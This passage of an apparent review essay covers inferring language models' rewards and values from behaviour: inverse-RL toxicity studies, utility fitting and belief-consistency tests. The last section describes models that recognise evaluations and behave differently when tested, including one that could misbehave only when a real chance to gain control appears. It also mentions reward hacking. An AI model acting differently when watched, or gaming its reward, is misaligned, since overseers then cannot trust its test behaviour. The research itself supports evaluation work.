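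Another result suggests that the accuracy of the recovered rewards didn't come mainly from the models' behaviour. On a standard set of prompts, the original training cut the smaller model's probability of toxic text from 12.4% to 6.7%, but the larger model's only from 23.7% to 22.2%. The larger model's behaviour had changed much less and so provided less evidence about the reward, yet its recovered reward was more accurate. The larger network may have had better internal features for detecting toxicity.

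The team then trained the original models on the recovered rewards. Toxicity fell to 6.2% and 22.3%, about as far as it had with the true reward.

Joselowitz and colleagues also looked at non-identifiability by saving the smaller model's reward function after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these functions classified sentences about equally well but gave them very different scores. Some penalised toxic text heavily, while others gave large rewards to non-toxic text. They consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose the function that suits the task or combine several.

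Some of the variety among the 60 functions doesn't affect behaviour, however. Scoring toxic text at −10 and other text at 0 leads to the same behaviour as scoring them at 0 and 10, because every answer gets exactly one score. The functions also come from successive stages of one run, so they may not represent all the reward functions that fit. A more important ambiguity would be between a reward that penalises insults and one that penalises certain words. The two would give similar scores to most test sentences but different scores to a polite sentence that quotes an insult.

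### How the Alignment Auditor works

Bou and colleagues infer a distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. They trained six models from the Pythia, SmolLM and Llama families to avoid toxic text, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward. The models had between 70 million and 1 billion parameters. Before this training, they wrote toxic continuations for 12–26% of a set of high-risk prompts. Afterwards, most of the models did so for 2% or less.

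For each prompt, the Auditor takes one text $y^+$ from the trained model and one text $y^-$ from the original model. It assumes that the trained model prefers its own text with probability

$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\alpha\,\theta^\top[\phi(y^+) - \phi(y^-)]\big)}$$

where $\phi$ lists the features of a text, $\theta$ holds their weights in the reward, and $\alpha$ is a fixed number that determines how closely choices follow the reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a common formula for noisy choices between two options.

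No model actually chose between the two texts, but the formula has another justification. Imagine someone who sees both texts and has to guess which one the trained model wrote. Under the training formula above, the odds that it wrote $y^+$ and the original model wrote $y^-$, compared with the reverse, are

$$\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y^- \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y^+ \mid x)} = \exp\big(\beta\,[r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)]\big)$$

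The unknown constant $c(x)$ cancels, and the result is the Bradley–Terry model with $\alpha = \beta$. The likelihood is therefore correct if training reached its theoretical optimum and the observer has the right value of $\alpha$.

This derivation also shows a limit of the method. The Auditor compares a model with its earlier version, so it infers only what the latest stage of training rewarded. Any objective that both versions shared, even a dangerous one, would cancel out.

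Bou and colleagues describe their normal prior on the weights as a belief that no feature matters more than any other, but the earlier check with 2,048 features showed that such a prior can imply nearly absolute preferences. They leave other priors, such as one under which only a few features are likely to matter, to future work.

The Auditor processes the data in five equal rounds, using the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. With exact calculations, this would give the same final posterior as using all the data at once, so the benefit comes from having more data, not from the rounds. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the posterior narrowed in every round, and the predictions about pairs of texts became more accurate and better calibrated.

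### Uncertainty and reward hacking

Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's inferred reward and the distance of its features from the training data. They conclude that the model is aware of its own uncertainty and reliably flags unfamiliar inputs. However, a linear reward makes a high correlation likely whatever the data contain. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of weight $i$ in their approximate posterior, the variance is

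$$\operatorname{Var}[R(y)] = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,\phi_i(y)^2$$

Each feature is measured from its average in the training data. Doubling the distance of all a text's features from average quadruples the variance, no matter what the Auditor has learned. Before the first observation, when every $\sigma_i$ is the same, the variance is a constant times the squared distance from the average. The warning is still useful for texts with unusual features, but it can't detect when an ordinary-looking text comes from a situation in which the model would pursue something else.

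In a final test, the team trained the original Llama model on the posterior mean of the reward. With the estimates from rounds 2 to 5, toxicity fell about as far as it had with the true reward, and the text stayed fluent. Training on the first-round estimate led to reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways the designers didn't intend. The model's text drifted off topic, included fragments such as "Edit. And", and was more toxic than with the later estimates.

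A rough estimate of the reward can work well on typical texts and still fail in training, because training pushes the model towards texts with extreme scores, which may be high only because the estimate is wrong. The team also used only the posterior mean, which discarded the Auditor's information about uncertainty. They could have subtracted a penalty for variance from the reward, to discourage the model from writing texts for which the Auditor's estimate was very uncertain.

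### What a shrinking posterior shows

Bou and colleagues treat the steady narrowing of the posterior as concrete evidence that non-identifiability is falling. They measure the narrowing by the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, which in their approximation is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. Like the averages discussed earlier, this sum can fall even if the data provide no information about some of the weights, so a fall shows that the posterior has contracted but not that the weights have been identified. Treating the weights as independent can also exaggerate the contraction.

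A better test would start with a known ambiguity. Researchers could train one model to avoid toxic text and another to avoid the words on a list, then choose prompts on which the two models behave the same way. A sound audit of either model should leave both rewards possible, however many of these prompts it uses. It should identify the right one only after the researchers add prompts that invite toxic remarks containing none of the listed words.

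The original experiments were also easier than a real audit. The true reward concerned one narrow property of text, which the features evidently captured well, and the team could check the reward they inferred against the classifier. They acknowledge that linear rewards are too restrictive for complex behaviour and that weak features can hide what matters.

### Utilities from stated choices

An observer without a known reward or an earlier version of the model can simply ask it what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B. The team asked each question in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome:

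$$P(x \succ y) = F\left(\frac{\mu(x) - \mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average utility of an outcome, $\sigma$ is how much the utility varies from one answer to the next, and $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. The team also presented the models with situations that lead to a good or bad outcome with some probability. Larger models tended to value these situations according to the outcomes they could lead to, which a one-step reward can't capture. This pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. In open-ended questions, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems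 have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

Their best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They calculated this by fitting the utility of $N$ lives in each country with a curve $a \ln N + b$. If $a$ is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is $\exp\big((b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a\big)$. The rate is ten if $a = 1$ and the gap between the two values of $b$ is 2.3, but also if $a = 0.1$ and the gap is 0.23. In the second case, the preference between countries is much weaker, and utility hardly depends on how many people live or die. The exchange rate alone doesn't distinguish these objectives.

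The answers may also depend on how the questions are presented. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's text instead of its number, doesn't change what a question means, but it often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries. The paper also reports that Mazeika and colleagues' high-level findings don't replicate when indifference is one of the answer options.

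Presenting each pair of outcomes in both orders cancels out a habit of answering A, but it makes a model with that habit look indifferent, because each outcome wins half the time. A forced choice can also make an indifferent model look as if it has preferences. If the model always picked the more familiar wording when two outcomes seemed equally good, the fitted utilities would be coherent, but they would describe how the model breaks ties.

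Mazeika and colleagues could reply that an "indifferent" option lets a model avoid revealing a preference. They note that a model may deny favouring one country's people when asked directly. More answers of the same kind won't settle whether the model is indifferent, because developers may have trained it to say it is. A more informative test would be to give the model a task in which the choice has consequences, such as dividing an aid budget, and see whether it makes the same trade-offs.

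### One reward function, several or none

If a model's answers depend on the format of the question, there may be no single reward function to find. An observer can discover this only if their prior gives some probability to the alternatives, because Bayesian updating can't raise a probability of zero.

Suppose a model faces the same choice ten times in each of two formats. Under one hypothesis, it picks the first option with the same unknown probability in both formats. Under the other, each format has its own probability. All the unknown probabilities have uniform priors. The observer starts out 90% sure that the formats make no difference:

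| Times the model picks the first option | Hypothesis that the data favour | Probability that the formats make no difference |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10, then 8 of 10 | Same probability, by 2.3 to 1 | 95% |
| 9 of 10, then 3 of 10 | Separate probabilities, by 18 to 1 | 33% |

An observer who considered only the first hypothesis would conclude from the second row that the model picks the first option about 60% of the time, which describes its behaviour poorly in both formats.

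The observer can also allow for cases in between. Let the reward in context $c$ be $r_c = r + \delta_c$, where $r$ is common to all contexts and the deviations $\delta_c$ have mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$. If $\tau = 0$, the model has one stable reward function. If $\tau$ is large, its rewards in familiar contexts reveal little about what it will pursue in a new one. The observer can put a prior on $\tau$ and estimate it from behaviour in several contexts, although a new context may differ from these more than they differ from each other.

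The possibility that the model has no reward function is harder to include. Every policy fits some reward function, so the observer needs a rival account that makes its own predictions. One is that the model repeats what it has written in similar situations, whatever the consequences. The two accounts predict different behaviour when the consequences change, just as a payment for reaching room B separated the optimiser from the fixed program.

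### Predicting held-out answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026) use this kind of test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* to find out whether language models have coherent beliefs. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher result. The researchers asked 16 questions about each case, including requests for a probability, practical decisions and bets.

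They assume that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, explains all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, the formula is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid z)}{P(\text{no} \mid z)} = a_j + b_j \log \frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad b_j > 0$$

The condition on $b_j$ means that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without such restrictions, a single number could encode any pattern of answers, so a good fit would prove nothing. After estimating $a_j$ and $b_j$, Smolin and Wilder infer $z$ for new cases from some of the answers and predict the rest.

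For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of held-out answers correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They remained accurate when Smolin and Wilder left out a whole area or a whole type of question while fitting the formula. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models' answers were much less predictable.

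They also posed the same decision in three equivalent ways: the model should act if the probability is above 20%, if missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or if it would take a bet that wins four points or loses one. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was a bet, but these effects were largely absent in the strongest model. The instability that Khan and colleagues found in older models may therefore be less severe in newer ones, though questions about values could still be more sensitive to wording than questions of fact.

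This study concerns beliefs, and most of its decision questions state the payoffs, but the same method could measure rewards when a question leaves the payoffs out. If a model recommends a kidney test whenever its degree of belief is above 20%, it behaves as if missing a case were four times as bad as an unnecessary test. An observer could then check whether this ratio predicts the model's decisions in other cases. The observer would need to measure the model's beliefs separately, because different combinations of wants and beliefs can lead to the same choices, as in the example of the mixed-up doors.

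A further experiment suggests that an inferred objective may be partly specific to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. If rewards vary in the same way, an observer should sample many conversations before attributing an objective to the model as a whole.

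### Models that can recognise a test

Held-out questions are still test questions, and a model may behave differently when nobody is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about this problem under three assumptions:

1. The evaluators observe the model in a finite set of situations.
2. The possible objectives include some under which the model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being evaluated.
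3. Two of the possible objectives lead to the same behaviour in every situation the evaluators observe but different behaviour elsewhere.

No behavioural test within this set of situations can then distinguish the two objectives. This follows almost immediately from the third assumption, and it is the same problem as a feasible set with several members. More importantly, signs of evaluation make the third assumption easy to satisfy, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

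Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. One avoids lava everywhere, while the other takes risky shortcuts when it sees few guardrails. The tests always included guardrails beside the lava. In 100,000 test runs, each agent failed about 0.01% of the time. When the guardrails were present only half the time, the first agent failed in 0.02% of runs and the second in 48%.

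Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to respond differently when a notice stated that it was being evaluated. The model gave the intended response every time with the exact notices from training, but only 16% of the time when they were reworded. Because this training was easy, Santos-Grueiro doubts that a bias towards simple solutions would prevent such behaviour. But the model was explicitly trained to make this distinction, so the experiment shows that such models are possible without showing that ordinary training tends to produce them.

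Tests can't change the odds between objectives they can't distinguish, so how likely a model is to have one rather than another depends on the prior. Counting arguments are used to estimate that prior.

Other evidence can weaken the assumptions. Evaluators can make tests resemble real use more closely, so that the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. Let $I$ be the mutual information, in nats, between what the model sees and whether it is being tested, with tests and real use equally likely. Santos-Grueiro shows that the probability of any action can differ between tests and real use by at most $\sqrt{2I}$. If $I = 0.005$, the difference is at most 10 percentage points.

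This bound applies to an average over all situations, so it can allow a large difference in rare ones. Suppose one real situation in 1,000 is unmistakably real, and the others look exactly like tests. Then $I$ is only about 0.00035, and the bound limits the difference to 2.6 percentage points. The model could still misbehave in every unmistakable situation, such as a real opportunity to gain control of something important. Monitoring the model in use would add to the situations observed, but it can't cover opportunities that haven't arisen yet.

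The remaining option is to look inside the model. Two objectives that lead to the same test behaviour may involve different computations, and Santos-Grueiro argues that evaluators should record internal activity along with outputs. This isn't guaranteed to work, and evaluators would still have to interpret that activity. For instance, activity that differs between tests and real use shows that the model distinguishes the two, but the distinction may not affect its behaviour.
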